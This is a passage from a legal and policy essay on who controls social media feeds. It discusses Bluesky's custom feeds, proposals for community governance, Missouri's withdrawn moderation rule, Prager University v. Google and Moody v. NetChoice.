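Feed makers who want more control filter by who is posting instead of what the post says. One news feed admits only organisations that its maker has checked. An art feed admits only artists below a certain number of followers, so well-known artists lose their usual advantage. Three makers wrote their own software. One gives each reader recommendations drawn from the accounts that reader follows, and another had to serve a million people at once during major events.

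Hardly anyone earns money from custom feeds. The maker of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated that ads had brought in $2,000 to $3,000 over a year, and donated about half of that to projects that develop the AT Protocol. A toolmaker who hosts thousands of feeds had about 150 donors, but their donations stopped covering server costs when use grew around the American elections. Others give mostly time, including one who had sent thousands of messages telling people that custom feeds exist and conceded that this could not continue.

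### Curation changes hands

Zhou and colleagues compare feeds by asking who holds three powers: to host a feed, to curate it and to contribute to it.

| Kind of feed | Who hosts it | Who sets the rule | Who can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's or Instagram's main feed | The company | The company | Anyone may post, but the company's ranking decides who sees it |
| Custom feed run as a service | A toolmaker or the feed maker | The feed maker | Readers have no direct way to add posts |
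| Custom feed run as a community | A toolmaker or the feed maker | The feed maker | Members, for example by adding a hashtag |
| Tool for building one's own feed | The reader's device or server | The reader | Only the reader's own feed is affected |

Someone sets the rule in every row, so Bluesky has changed who curates but still has curation, as the unavoidability argument predicts. In the five-post example, a choice of feeds would let the reader pick the ordering rule, but she would still have time for only two posts, so three authors would go unread.

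But the reader can now reject the rule without leaving the network. On Bluesky she can switch feed makers and keep her followers, whereas on X or Facebook a person who dislikes both the ranked feed and the newest-first feed has to give up her followers to escape them.

"Regulation" is mostly the wrong word for curation's effect on readers who pick their own curator. Someone who subscribes to an art feed that bans AI-generated images has adopted that rule for herself, much as she might subscribe to a magazine for its editor's taste. Schmidt's worry about "alien control" has little force against a feed she can drop at any time.

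Unlike a feed's subscribers, the author of an excluded post did not choose the feed maker, and she usually has no right of appeal. How much this matters depends on the size of the feed. Exclusion from a feed with three subscribers does an author almost no harm, and she can start a rival feed the same afternoon. The maker of a feed that tens of thousands of people like has power closer to that of a trade journal's editor. Bluesky's own takedowns are regulation in the same sense as Facebook's, since they apply to people who never agreed to a particular curator.

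Feed makers also make the same sort of judgments that people complain about from Meta. One person who runs a feed for a professional community allows posts about Israel bombing hospitals, judging them medically relevant, and expects some readers to take offence. That person had left other platforms because they suppressed such posts.

Readers may also choose a feed without knowing much about its curator. Some toolmakers publish the full rule for every feed they host, but subscribers to most feeds can see only the description and the posts. One feed maker turned a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that someone could buy a popular feed and quietly change its politics. Publishing the rules would expose such changes, but it would also show spammers which keywords to use. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing readers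 examples of what a feed includes and excludes.

### Why most people keep the feed they are given

Monteiro cites an estimate that at most a few per cent of users touch the ranking controls on most platforms. That estimate came from platforms where the controls are limited. Bluesky offers far more choice, but its figures are not obviously better. Of its 88,302 custom feeds, 44% had no likes, half of the rest had three or fewer, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

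All the feeds together had about 1.32 million likes, and the researchers found 31.8 million active accounts. Since one account can like several feeds, at most about 4% of those accounts had liked any. Likes are only a rough guide to use, because people can read a feed without liking it and Bluesky does not release figures on who has pinned or opened one.

Monteiro expects few people to use reforms that rely on individual choice, just as few have the time or knowledge to manage their privacy settings. He draws on the constitutional scholar Daryl Levinson's observation that power given to one institution often passes to whoever actually makes the decisions. If users have the right to choose a feed but stay with the default, that power returns to the company. That is how Meta could change what nearly everyone saw by changing one setting.

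Bluesky's feed makers blame the app more than the readers for the low uptake of feeds. Seven of them wanted the company to do more to help people find feeds. One said that the tab for finding feeds still showed the same popular ones as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. If they are right, a design decision that Bluesky could change explains part of the low uptake. But a better list would also have to be ranked, and whoever ranked it would gain power over which feeds people find. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem about their own suggestion to recommend feeds according to each user's interests.

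A second reply is that people can use detailed controls when given them, as participants did in experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. They also give a good reason to offer the choice. Some people want unreliable posts hidden, while others want to see them so that they can talk to relatives who believe them, and no default can suit both groups. But participants in an experiment have agreed to spend time on the controls, and most people who open an app have not.

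Feed makers also know less about their readers than a commercial platform does. Bluesky can record clicks and views for Discover. For a long time, makers could tell that someone had liked a post and had used their feed at about that time, but not whether the like came from the feed. Bluesky recently began sending makers the same detailed data it uses for Discover, which one maker said allows "real recommendation work". A toolmaker was uneasy because several parties instead of one would then know each reader's behaviour. Matching TikTok's recommendations would require the kind of data collection that made many people leave the older platforms.

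As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised feed called "For You" became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. They take this as a sign that even in an open system the most popular feeds copy those of older platforms. A defender could answer that people chose this feed from among 100,000 and can drop it, whereas Instagram users cannot drop its ranking and still have a personalised feed there. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about power, but a weaker one to the complaint about quality, because Milli and colleagues found that people engage with political posts they would rather not see.

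Feed makers disagree about whether their unpaid labour is a problem. One warned that Bluesky would alienate its most loyal supporters if it moved away from hobbyists. Another thought that someone who builds and maintains a feed "has a right to ask for a couple of bucks". Charging is difficult because anyone can copy a simple keyword feed and offer it without advertisements. This competition protects readers, but it also means a feed may deteriorate when its maker gets bored. Volunteers have kept Reddit's boards going for years, though Reddit pays for the servers.

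### Giving the choice to communities

Monteiro objects to middleware mainly because it turns users into customers. They pick from what the market supplies, and if the suppliers depend on advertising, their feeds may end up much like today's. One supplier might also come to dominate, as Google dominates web search. His alternative, platform federalism, would give the choice to organised groups of users.

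He models the division of powers on federal states. Existing user communities, such as Facebook Groups or Reddit's boards, would have primary authority over their own content rules, ranking and features. The company would keep a short list of powers for problems no single community can handle, such as child sexual abuse material and coordinated manipulation by networks of fake accounts. A written compact would set out who holds which powers. Assemblies of users would draft demands and bargain with the company over its terms, as a trade union does, and an independent body or a court would settle disputes.

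Ranking would vary by community. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView board, people post opinions and award a point, called a delta, to anyone who changes their mind. Monteiro suggests that such a community might put posts by people with many deltas first, while another might show the newest posts first.

Reddit already looks a little like this, but its communities hold their powers only as long as the company allows. In 2023 volunteer moderators restricted access to thousands of boards to protest new charges for the data connections that outside apps relied on, and Reddit took over some of the boards. Under a compact, the communities could have challenged the takeovers as a breach or left together. Monteiro thinks a community could vote to move to another network and take the data of all members who hadn't opted out, which would spare people from having to leave one by one and lose touch.

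The word "regulation" fits this scheme better than it fits Bluesky's feeds, because communities would make and enforce rules for their members. Monteiro defends the scheme on the grounds that the people who make the rules would also live under them. This defence is most convincing for members who have a vote and can leave, and less so for a dissenter in the only large group for her town or illness. Monteiro admits that community moderators can be arbitrary or even corrupt, but argues that breaking up the companies' much greater power should still come first.

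The scheme would need considerable changes to work on TikTok, where most viewers belong to no community. Companies are also unlikely to adopt it voluntarily. Meta spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of its decisions to remove posts, but never gave the board authority over ranking or design. Monteiro would therefore use Section 230 immunity as an incentive.

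Users can share the decision without a full constitution. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Improving social media for democratic discourse* a daily ballot in which users vote on a temporary priority for the feed, such as more local news. The minority would see the majority's choice, but only for a short time.

### Missouri's attempt to require a choice

Bluesky chose to allow outside moderators. In January 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, announced that he would require large platforms to do the same, as the law firm WilmerHale's *Missouri Attorney General Promulgates Algorithmic Freedom Regulation* (2025) reported. His proposed rule would have classified denying users an outside moderator as an unfair business practice under the state's consumer protection law. It would have affected platforms with at least 50 million active users in the United States,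 according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Fiscal Note*.

Platforms would have had to show each user a list of competing moderators when the user opened an account and at least every six months after that. The Missouri Attorney General specified that no option could be selected in advance and that the screen could not favour the platform's own service. Platforms would also have had to make their systems work fully with whichever moderator the user picked. The ban on a preselected option addressed the problem that Monteiro identifies, since users could not have kept a default by doing nothing. The proposal would have gone further than European Union law, which requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling but lets them build that feed themselves.

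The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group that generally opposes such mandates, told the state that the rule was technically unworkable and dangerous to privacy. It compared the required access to the architecture behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app collected data about its users and their Facebook friends. It also argued that moderation is built into a platform's other systems, so no one can simply plug in a replacement. Bluesky shows that outside moderation can work on a network designed for it, where nearly all posts are public. Many Facebook posts are meant only for friends, and the person who wrote one might not want it read by an outside moderator that a friend chose.

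The legal objection was that a state may not interfere with a platform's selection of posts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, argued that the Supreme Court's reasoning against Texas in *Moody* would apply equally to Missouri. Bailey said he was following *Moody*, because the Court had said governments may enforce competition laws to protect access to information. Masnick replied in Techdirt's *Missouri AG Thinks Supreme Court Ruling Lets Him Control Social Media Moderation* that the Court had mentioned those laws to contrast them with orders about what a platform must carry. He called outside moderation "actually a great idea", but objected to a state declaring companies lawbreakers for not adopting it.

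Missouri's best answer would have been that its rule left the decision to users and, unlike the Texas law, did not tell anyone how to moderate. But the company would still have had to run its service with someone else's selection in place of its own.

No court considered either argument. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Former Missouri Attorney General Quietly Withdraws First of Its Kind Content Moderation*, no publicly available comments supported the rule, and Bailey's office withdrew it in September 2025, just before he left office. In the official notice, published in the Missouri Secretary of State's *Missouri Register* (2025), his office cited technical feasibility and denied that doubts about his legal authority had played any part. A later attorney general could therefore propose a more workable version and defend it in court.

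## Prager University v. Google: is a platform a public square?

Missouri's attorney general wanted to place a new duty on platforms, whereas PragerU, a conservative media group, argued that the Constitution already imposed one. PragerU claimed that YouTube had become a public square, so Google, YouTube's owner, had to respect free speech there as a city must in its parks. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected this claim in *Prager University v. Google* in February 2020.

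### A filter for schools and libraries

Prager University, or PragerU, awards no degrees. The talk show host Dennis Prager founded it, and it makes short videos that present conservative views to people of high school, college and graduate school age. It had posted more than 250 of them on YouTube, according to Justia's summary of a related California case, *Prager University v. Google LLC*.

The dispute concerned Restricted Mode, an optional filter that hides videos YouTube considers too mature for some viewers. Individuals can switch it on, as can schools, libraries and businesses for the people they serve. The law professor Eugene Volokh reprinted much of the court's opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *YouTube Isn't Bound by the First Amendment*. According to the opinion, the filter can hide videos about drugs, sex and violence, including violence in the news, and detailed videos about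 war, terrorism or political conflicts. Software marks some videos by examining their titles, descriptions and language, and users mark others by hand. A video's maker can appeal to a human reviewer.

YouTube hid several dozen of PragerU's videos from people using its optional filter and stopped ads from running on some. Only 1.5 to 2% of users watched YouTube through the filter, so if their tastes were average, a filtered video lost at most about one potential viewer in fifty. But PragerU makes its videos for students, and schools can turn on the filter, so the loss probably fell on the audience it most wanted. The videos stayed up, and the viewer or the school chose to use the filter, but YouTube decided what the filter would hide.

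PragerU sued in October 2017. Courthouse News reported that Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the case in March 2018, finding that YouTube was not a "state actor".

### When a private company counts as the state

A state actor is a private body that courts treat as part of the government, so the First Amendment restrains it too. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a case about cable television, describes three ways this can happen. The government may have forced the private body to act as it did, become closely involved in its work, or given it a job that belongs to government. PragerU argued that running a place for public debate was a government job and that YouTube was doing it.

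Lawyers call such a place a public forum. Streets and parks count because people have long used them to speak and assemble. A government can also create a public forum on purpose, for example by opening a city theatre to all comers. Officials may not turn speakers away from a public forum because of their opinions.

PragerU's best precedent was the Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its houses, sewers, pavements and a block of shops, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was distributing religious literature near the post office when someone warned her that she needed a permit and would not get one. She refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. The Court reversed the conviction.

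Justice Black's opinion contains two ideas that later cases separated. One is that Chickasaw worked like any other American town, and its residents needed uncensored information as much as other citizens did. The other is that owners who open their property to the public for their own gain must accept more limits on how they treat the people who use it. The second idea fits YouTube well, since it invites anyone to upload videos and earns money from advertising, but the comparison with a town fits poorly because YouTube has no residents, sewers or police.

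In 1968 the Supreme Court relied on *Marsh* to protect picketing at a privately owned shopping centre. In *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972), it ruled against people whose leaflets had nothing to do with the shops, and by 1976 it had confined *Marsh* to places where a private owner does everything a town government does. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought this was a mistake, and wrote in 1980 that shopping centre owners had in effect taken over from the state as keepers of the places where people speak, and used the state's trespass law to keep speakers out. A platform can hide a video with software, without trespass law or the police, which makes the company's control more complete but the state's part in it harder to identify.

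*Halleck* weakened PragerU's position while its appeal was pending. New York requires cable companies to set aside channels that air whatever the public submits, first come, first served. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network, to run such channels. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez submitted a film that accused the network of serving the city's elites instead of local residents. The network aired the film but suspended both after a further dispute. The network cited threats to staff in the film and an earlier physical altercation, while they said it was punishing them for their views.

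The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the network was not a state actor. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out that private owners have always offered places to speak. His opinion, quoted in Eric Goldman's *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors* (2019), gives the examples of grocery store bulletin boards and open mic nights at comedy clubs. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the city had picked the network to run a forum that the law required, so the network had not simply decided to enter a market.

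Her argument that the cable network was a state actor was strong, but it would not have helped PragerU. No government picked YouTube to host the nation's videos, and YouTube has reserved the right to remove them, whereas the law gave the network no editorial control. If the network was not a state actor, YouTube could hardly be one.

### What the "modern public square" decided

Supporters of the public square view also cite *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017). The state had barred registered sex offenders from social media sites that they knew allowed minors to join, and it convicted Lester Packingham under that law after he posted on Facebook about a dismissed traffic ticket. When the Supreme Court struck down the law, Justice Kennedy called social media part of "the modern public square".

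Packingham v. North Carolina concerned a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use many social media sites. The decision limits the government's power to keep people off Facebook. It did not decide what Facebook itself may do, so the Ninth Circuit dismissed PragerU's comparison in a footnote.

Justice Alito agreed with the result in *Packingham* but refused to join what he called the Court's "undisciplined dicta", or remarks unnecessary to the decision. He feared that people would take the comparison with streets and parks to mean that states could hardly keep even dangerous offenders off any website. According to *Minimalism Mingling with Maximalism*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he quoted the Court's comparison with approval in 2024, when he was more sympathetic to states that wanted to restrain platforms. The comparison can support more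 regulation if one fears the company, or less if one fears the state.

### Why size did not matter

The Ninth Circuit's test made YouTube's market share irrelevant, though PragerU's lawyer told the court that YouTube controlled 95% of public video engagement worldwide. Under that test, a private body counts as the state only if it does something that governments, and only governments, have traditionally done. The Supreme Court has found very few such functions, chiefly running elections and running a company town. Private people have long hosted other people's speech, so YouTube would fail the test whatever its market share. In the Ninth Circuit's opinion, YouTube could be a typical public square of the internet and still be private.

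PragerU also argued that YouTube had made itself a public forum, citing the company's promises of free expression and an executive's statement to Congress that YouTube was a neutral public forum. The judges rejected this argument. They held that only a government can create a public forum, and declined to adopt what they called a "novel opt-in theory of the First Amendment", according to Eric Goldman's *YouTube Isn’t a State Actor (DUH)*. PragerU's false advertising claim failed partly because the judges treated YouTube's slogans about giving everyone a voice as boasts too vague to prove false.

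The Ninth Circuit had already reached the same conclusion about AOL, an early internet provider, about 20 years earlier. Goldman, a law professor who thinks the argument has never had merit, lists failed suits against Facebook, Twitter, Yelp and several search engines. McLaughlin (2021), in *How to Regulate Online Platforms*, takes *Prager* to mean that being big does not by itself oblige a platform to be neutral.

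Judges have practical reasons to disregard a platform's size when deciding whether the First Amendment binds it. The Constitution sets no number of users at which a company becomes a government, whereas a legislature or an attorney general can simply choose one, as Missouri did with its threshold of 50 million. Binding large platforms would also have drastic consequences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported YouTube in the case, warned that a platform bound by the First Amendment could not remove nudity that falls short of obscenity, violent footage that threatens nobody, or falsehoods that harm no one. A children's video site bound by it would face the same limits unless courts found a way to exempt it.

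A platform can still become a state actor if the government forces it to act. The *Harvard Law Review* comment warns that *Halleck* could make this harder to prove, because its reasoning depends so much on who owns the property, while governments often censor online speech by pressuring the private companies that carry it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), officials had repeatedly contacted platforms about removing posts, and the Supreme Court ended the case without deciding whether they had acted unconstitutionally. Murray, in *Beyond Coercion*, thinks courts should ask more than whether officials coerced a company or merely persuaded it, since steady pressure can have much the same effect as coercion.

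Officials' own pages raise a separate question because the government has some control over them. *Private Platforms and Public Speech* describes a case in which a federal appeals court found that a local official had violated the First Amendment on her Facebook page. Another court held that the personal accounts of Kentucky's governor were not public forums. Both cases concerned what the official had done, not Facebook's own rules.

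### The shopping centre in California

A speaker who cannot rely on the federal Constitution may still have rights under state law. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980, text at FindLaw), high school students set up a card table in the courtyard of a California shopping centre with more than 65 shops, ten restaurants and a cinema. They were collecting signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism. A guard told them to leave because the centre banned all petitions, and suggested they use the public pavement outside.

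California's highest court held that the state constitution protected the students. The owner then argued in the US Supreme Court that California was taking his property and forcing him to host other people's opinions. The Court unanimously upheld the ruling. It reasoned that a state may give its people more freedom of speech than the federal Constitution does, and that the students had not interfered with the centre's business. It added that people were unlikely to mistake the students' views for the owner's, that the state had not chosen the message, and that the owner could put up a sign disowning it.

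*PruneYard* allows a state to open private property to speakers but does not require it to. By the Court's reasoning, a platform looks much like the shopping centre, since few people think YouTube agrees with every video it carries. But the students' table took up a corner of a large courtyard and displaced no one, while a recommended video takes a place that another video would have had. *PruneYard* is therefore a better comparison for storing a video than for recommending it. EFF reports that the Supreme Court said in 2024 that *PruneYard* applies only if the host is not engaged in expression of its own.

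A plaintiff had already tried the shopping centre theory against Twitter and lost, as Goldman's list shows. PragerU also sued under California law and lost those claims too.

### Private power and the final censor

A person can think that the Ninth Circuit applied the law correctly but that the law leaves a serious danger unaddressed, and Langvardt's view is close to this. Langvardt argues that twentieth-century free speech law restrained only the final censor, then the state. A writer rejected by one newspaper could try another, but nobody could escape a censor backed by police. Langvardt thinks a few technology companies now have comparable power without comparable limits.

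One of Langvardt's examples is Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack. In 2017 Prince withdrew that protection from a neo-Nazi site, then told staff that he had done it because he "woke up in a bad mood" and that nobody should have such power. That year Facebook was also suspending the accounts of Rohingya groups that were reporting on the ethnic cleansing of their people in Myanmar. Langvardt also asks what will happen when a company falls into authoritarian hands, or when a chief executive gives in to government pressure during a national crisis. Because a state could use this private power, even someone who worries only about governments has reason to share those fears.

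He considers four responses. A public agency could check that moderation follows First Amendment principles, users could get switches to turn restrictions on and off, companies could be required to publish their rules, or the public could leave matters as they are. He finds serious faults in the first three and thinks the fourth is the most dangerous. Bluesky's labellers work rather like the switches he describes, although Bluesky adopted them by choice.

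Others have made the case in different terms. *First Amendment Governance*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, grants that the state is the gravest danger to free speech but argues that dominant private companies can threaten it too, and that they may regulate themselves poorly because they pursue profit. Andersen (2024), in *Social Media, The Modern Public Forum*, proposes reviving *Marsh* and applying it to platforms. The legal scholar Genevieve Lakier, in a piece on *Halleck* subtitled *Property Wins Out Over Speech on the Supposedly Free-Speech Court*, criticizes the decision for putting owners' interests above speakers'.

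Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, traces the history behind this complaint. In Mei's account, the Supreme Court mainly sought to keep information circulating when it decided *Marsh* in the 1940s, but since the 1970s it has come to protect the editor's control over what appears. Mei expects courts to strike down most laws on platform moderation as a result, and warns that the First Amendment is turning into a general veto on governing. *Marsh* supports the contrast, since Justice Black weighed the owner's property rights against the public's freedom and put the public's freedom first. In *Halleck* the majority asked instead whether running public access channels had traditionally been a job for government alone, and then whether the city had a property interest in them.

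### Private rules as a form of freedom

Opponents of the public square view do not usually claim that the companies moderate well. EFF wants platforms to publish clear rules and let users appeal, but voluntarily. It argues that the remedy for bad moderation should not be a rule that makes most moderation impossible. FIRE, a free speech organisation, accepts that some companies have gone too far in restricting users, but says that government must not tell them which speech to host. AEI's *Online Platforms and the Wall of Separation Between Government and Private Action* argues that it should be very hard to treat a business as the government when the business's own expression is at stake.

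Respect for property is not the only reason for this position. If a platform were a public forum, a judge would have to decide whether YouTube hid a video for being violent or for being conservative. Every disputed removal could involve the state in choosing what people see. A platform that became a state actor would also lose First Amendment protection for its own choices, as McLaughlin's account of *Marsh* implies. A religious video site or a forum for abuse survivors needs to be able to turn people away, and a rule that bound every site open to the public would prevent that.

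Defenders of private rules add that speakers can go elsewhere. PragerU could publish on its own website or on a rival service, and most YouTube users could see the marked videos anyway. Brown argues more carefully that democracy requires citizens to have a real chance to influence politics in society at large, and that someone who loses a place on one platform may still have that chance. This is persuasive where there are several platforms of similar size, but much less so if PragerU's figure of 95% is close to right, because for video there would then be little difference between one platform and society at large.

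The same argument came up in *PruneYard*. A California trial court had ruled against the students because they had other effective ways to reach people. The Supreme Court held that California was free to disagree, without saying that the trial court was wrong. Leaving the question to the states seems sensible, since whether the alternatives are good enough depends on facts that vary by place and over time.

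Political loyalties have shifted during this debate, which is a reason to treat some of the confidence on each side with caution. McLaughlin notes that it was once mostly progressives who argued that private companies could violate free speech. *First Amendment Inversion* (2026), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how the two sides largely changed places in the fight over the Texas and Florida moderation laws. Conservatives used to insist on a strict line between public and private power and on full protection for corporations, while liberals accepted more regulation to distribute opportunities to speak more fairly. The merits of the argument do not depend on who is making it, but people seem to find private power more alarming when their own posts are removed.

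Volokh, who has worked for Google as a lawyer and made a video for PragerU, takes a middle position. He thought the Ninth Circuit's analysis was right, but in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (2021), which McLaughlin cites, he argued that the Constitution may let legislatures impose duties on platforms that it does not itself impose. He distinguished hosting from recommending. A law might require a large platform to let people keep their accounts and pages whatever their opinions, as a telephone company must, and still leave the platform free to choose what it recommends.

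McLaughlin objects that platforms make money by amplifying some messages and burying others, rather than simply passing them along. FIRE has more sympathy for rules on internet providers, web hosts and payment processors, which do not themselves express anything, but none for rules on what platforms host.

Volokh's distinction would have helped PragerU very little, because YouTube was already hosting its videos. The dispute was over who could find the videos and whether they could earn money. A right to be hosted would matter much more to an author whom a platform had banned. As with X's restricted posts, though, it would matter mainly to an author who already had a large following.

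## The Texas and Florida laws against moderation, and Moody v. NetChoice

PragerU asked judges to find a duty to carry speech in the Constitution. In 2021 Florida and Texas wrote such a duty into statute, which Volokh thought the Constitution might allow. Lawyers call these must-carry laws because they require a private company to carry speech it would rather exclude. The Texas Tribune reported that Republican leaders in Texas wanted to counter what they saw as bias against conservatives, and that the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol had strengthened that perception. Florida's legislators made much the same complaint.

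| | Florida, Senate Bill 7072 | Texas, House Bill 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Online services with over $100 million in yearly revenue or over 100 million monthly users | Social media platforms with over 50 million monthly users in the United States |
| Whose posts it protects | Political candidates, "journalistic enterprises" and, more loosely, all users | Every user, whatever their opinion |
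| Main duty | Not to ban candidates, not to rank posts by or about them up or down, and to apply the platform's own rules consistently | Not to "censor" anyone because of viewpoint |
| Explanations | A "thorough rationale" within seven days of removing or altering a post | A reason for each removal, and a reply to any appeal within 14 days |

Florida's law set fines of up to $250,000 a day for banning a candidate for statewide office and required platforms to let users opt out of ranking. According to EFF, its definition of a journalistic enterprise was broad enough to include popular streamers on YouTube and Twitch. The law also exempted any company that owned a theme park in the state, but Florida repealed that exemption in 2022, after its governor's dispute with Disney.

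Texas defined censoring a post to include cutting off its income, "de-boosting" it and denying it equal visibility. Both laws covered ranking as well as deletion, so a company could not have complied by limiting a post's reach, as X does, instead of deleting it.

Both states assumed that a platform can carry posts without taking sides. Texas applied this assumption more consistently because its law protected every opinion equally. Florida's law required even treatment in one clause but special treatment for candidates and news organisations in others.

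### The telephone and the newspaper

The legal case for the Texas law starts from common carrier law. English and American courts long required ferries and railways to take any customer who would pay, and telegraph and telephone companies later had similar duties. In House Bill 20, the Texas legislature declared the largest platforms common carriers "by virtue of their market dominance". Justice Clarence Thomas had sketched the argument in April 2021, in an opinion on a lawsuit about Trump blocking his critics on Twitter. He wrote that platforms, like telephone networks, carry information from one user to another, and that some face little real competition.

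The comparison of platforms to common carriers has some force. People don't assume that a telephone company agrees with its callers, and a person shut out of every large platform loses something that many people now rely on as much as a telephone. But platforms have always made users accept rules and have removed people who broke them. Supporters of the laws answer that a railway could remove a disorderly passenger and still be a common carrier. That is a fair answer about abusive accounts, but it doesn't address ranking, which a telephone company never has to do.

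The companies preferred to compare themselves to newspapers, and their best precedent was a Florida case. In 1972 Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' union, ran for the state legislature, and the *Miami Herald* published editorials against him. A Florida law gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply in the paper. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down, reasoning that the choice of what goes into a newspaper belongs to its editors.

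Facebook accepts nearly everything people submit, which no newspaper does. *Hurley* (1995) helped the companies argue that this difference did not matter. The veterans who organised Boston's St Patrick's Day parade let almost anyone march, but turned away a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans who wanted to march behind their own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered the veterans to admit the group. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that organisers with a lenient admissions policy still had the right to refuse the few messages they disliked.

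The comparison to a parade works better for a platform's written rules, which apply to everyone, than for the order in which a particular reader sees posts. Spectators all see the same parade, but each user sees a different feed, so it is harder to say what message a company sends through two billion feeds.

### Two appeals courts disagree

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade groups whose members include the owners of Facebook and YouTube, sued both states, and a federal judge in each state blocked its law before it took effect. In Texas, Judge Robert Pitman rejected the common carrier argument. People Newspapers, a local news publisher in Dallas, quotes him as finding that the platforms select users and content to convey a message about the kind of community they want.

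The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, agreed with most of this in May 2022. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that a platform that removes or demotes a post is acting on its own views about what is worth spreading. He added that a state cannot take away a company's First Amendment rights just by calling it a common carrier.

Four months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. Judge Andrew Oldham held that moderation was censorship of other people's speech and "not speech" itself. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, he likened platforms to "indispensable conduits for transporting information". He reasoned that even if moderation were speech, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. Trump had appointed both Newsom and Oldham, so the split did not follow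 party lines.

The courts also disagreed about requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions. Newsom thought that justifying millions of decisions a day would be so burdensome that companies would moderate less. Oldham saw no great burden, because the platforms already ran a complaints and appeals system and would only have to enlarge it. The burden depends heavily on how detailed an explanation must be. Software can attach the name of a rule to a million deletions, but writing a "thorough rationale" for each one would probably require people or a language model whose reasons a court would accept.

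### Why the Supreme Court sent the cases back

The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). All nine justices voted to set both rulings aside, because NetChoice had brought facial challenges and neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered. The lower courts had concentrated on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, asked how the laws would affect direct messages, Gmail's spam filter, customer reviews on Etsy, payments between friends on Venmo and rides on Uber. These uses matter because a law might interfere with speech when applied to a feed but not when applied to private messages.

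Kagan told the lower courts to compare the full range of the laws' constitutional and unconstitutional applications, as a facial challenge requires, but did not explain how to weigh one application against another. Facebook's feed might count the same as Etsy's reviews, or it might count for more because far more people use it. A law that is unconstitutional in its most important applications could survive a facial challenge if it is constitutional as applied to enough other services that nobody had in mind.

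Kagan then went further, mainly to correct the Fifth Circuit. She drew a rule from *Tornillo*, *Hurley* and cases about a cable system and a utility's newsletter. A state that makes someone host other people's views raises a First Amendment problem only if the host is expressing something of its own and the forced hosting would alter or disrupt that expression. The owner of the PruneYard shopping centre lost because his case did not meet this test.

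In Kagan's view, Facebook and YouTube met the condition because they publish standards about what they disfavour and write software to enforce them. They remove some posts, rank others lower and label others, producing a distinctive compilation. She thought it made no difference that they carry the great majority of what people submit, or that few readers would mistake a user's post for the company's opinion.

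The remaining question was whether Texas had a good enough reason to interfere. Courts usually ask how important the state's aim is and whether it is related to suppressing speech. Texas said that it wanted to correct the mix of opinions on large platforms. Kagan answered that the state may not "un-bias" private speech, and that the law would therefore fail even the more lenient of the usual tests. This reasoning bears directly on the neutrality premise, because it means Texas could not order Facebook to balance its feed even if the feed did lean left.

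A state law with a different aim might survive. In the 1990s the Court upheld a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations, although it agreed that choosing channels is expressive. Congress wanted to preserve free broadcast television for households without cable, not to balance opinions. The Nation (2024) took Kagan's approving discussion of that case as a sign that states could still regulate feeds for a different purpose.

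Only five justices endorsed the whole opinion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the general principles but not their application to Facebook and YouTube. Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch agreed only that the cases should go back to the lower courts. *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas*, from the think tank AEI, points out that this separated them from three fellow conservatives, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett.

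### Feeds that respond only to the user

Kagan limited the ruling in her fifth footnote. She wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they seem to want without regard to independent standards. Facebook and YouTube were different, because their written rules contain many judgments, the same for every reader, about which kinds of speech and which viewpoints do not deserve promotion.

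Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the footnote and explained in a separate opinion why it mattered. If managers decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build software to find them, she wrote, the company's judgment is protected even if no person looks at most of the deletions, because the software carries out a human decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* reprints this passage. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like, or about a company that uses an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and lets it determine what counts as hateful. In the second case, it may be hard to identify the person who made the choice.

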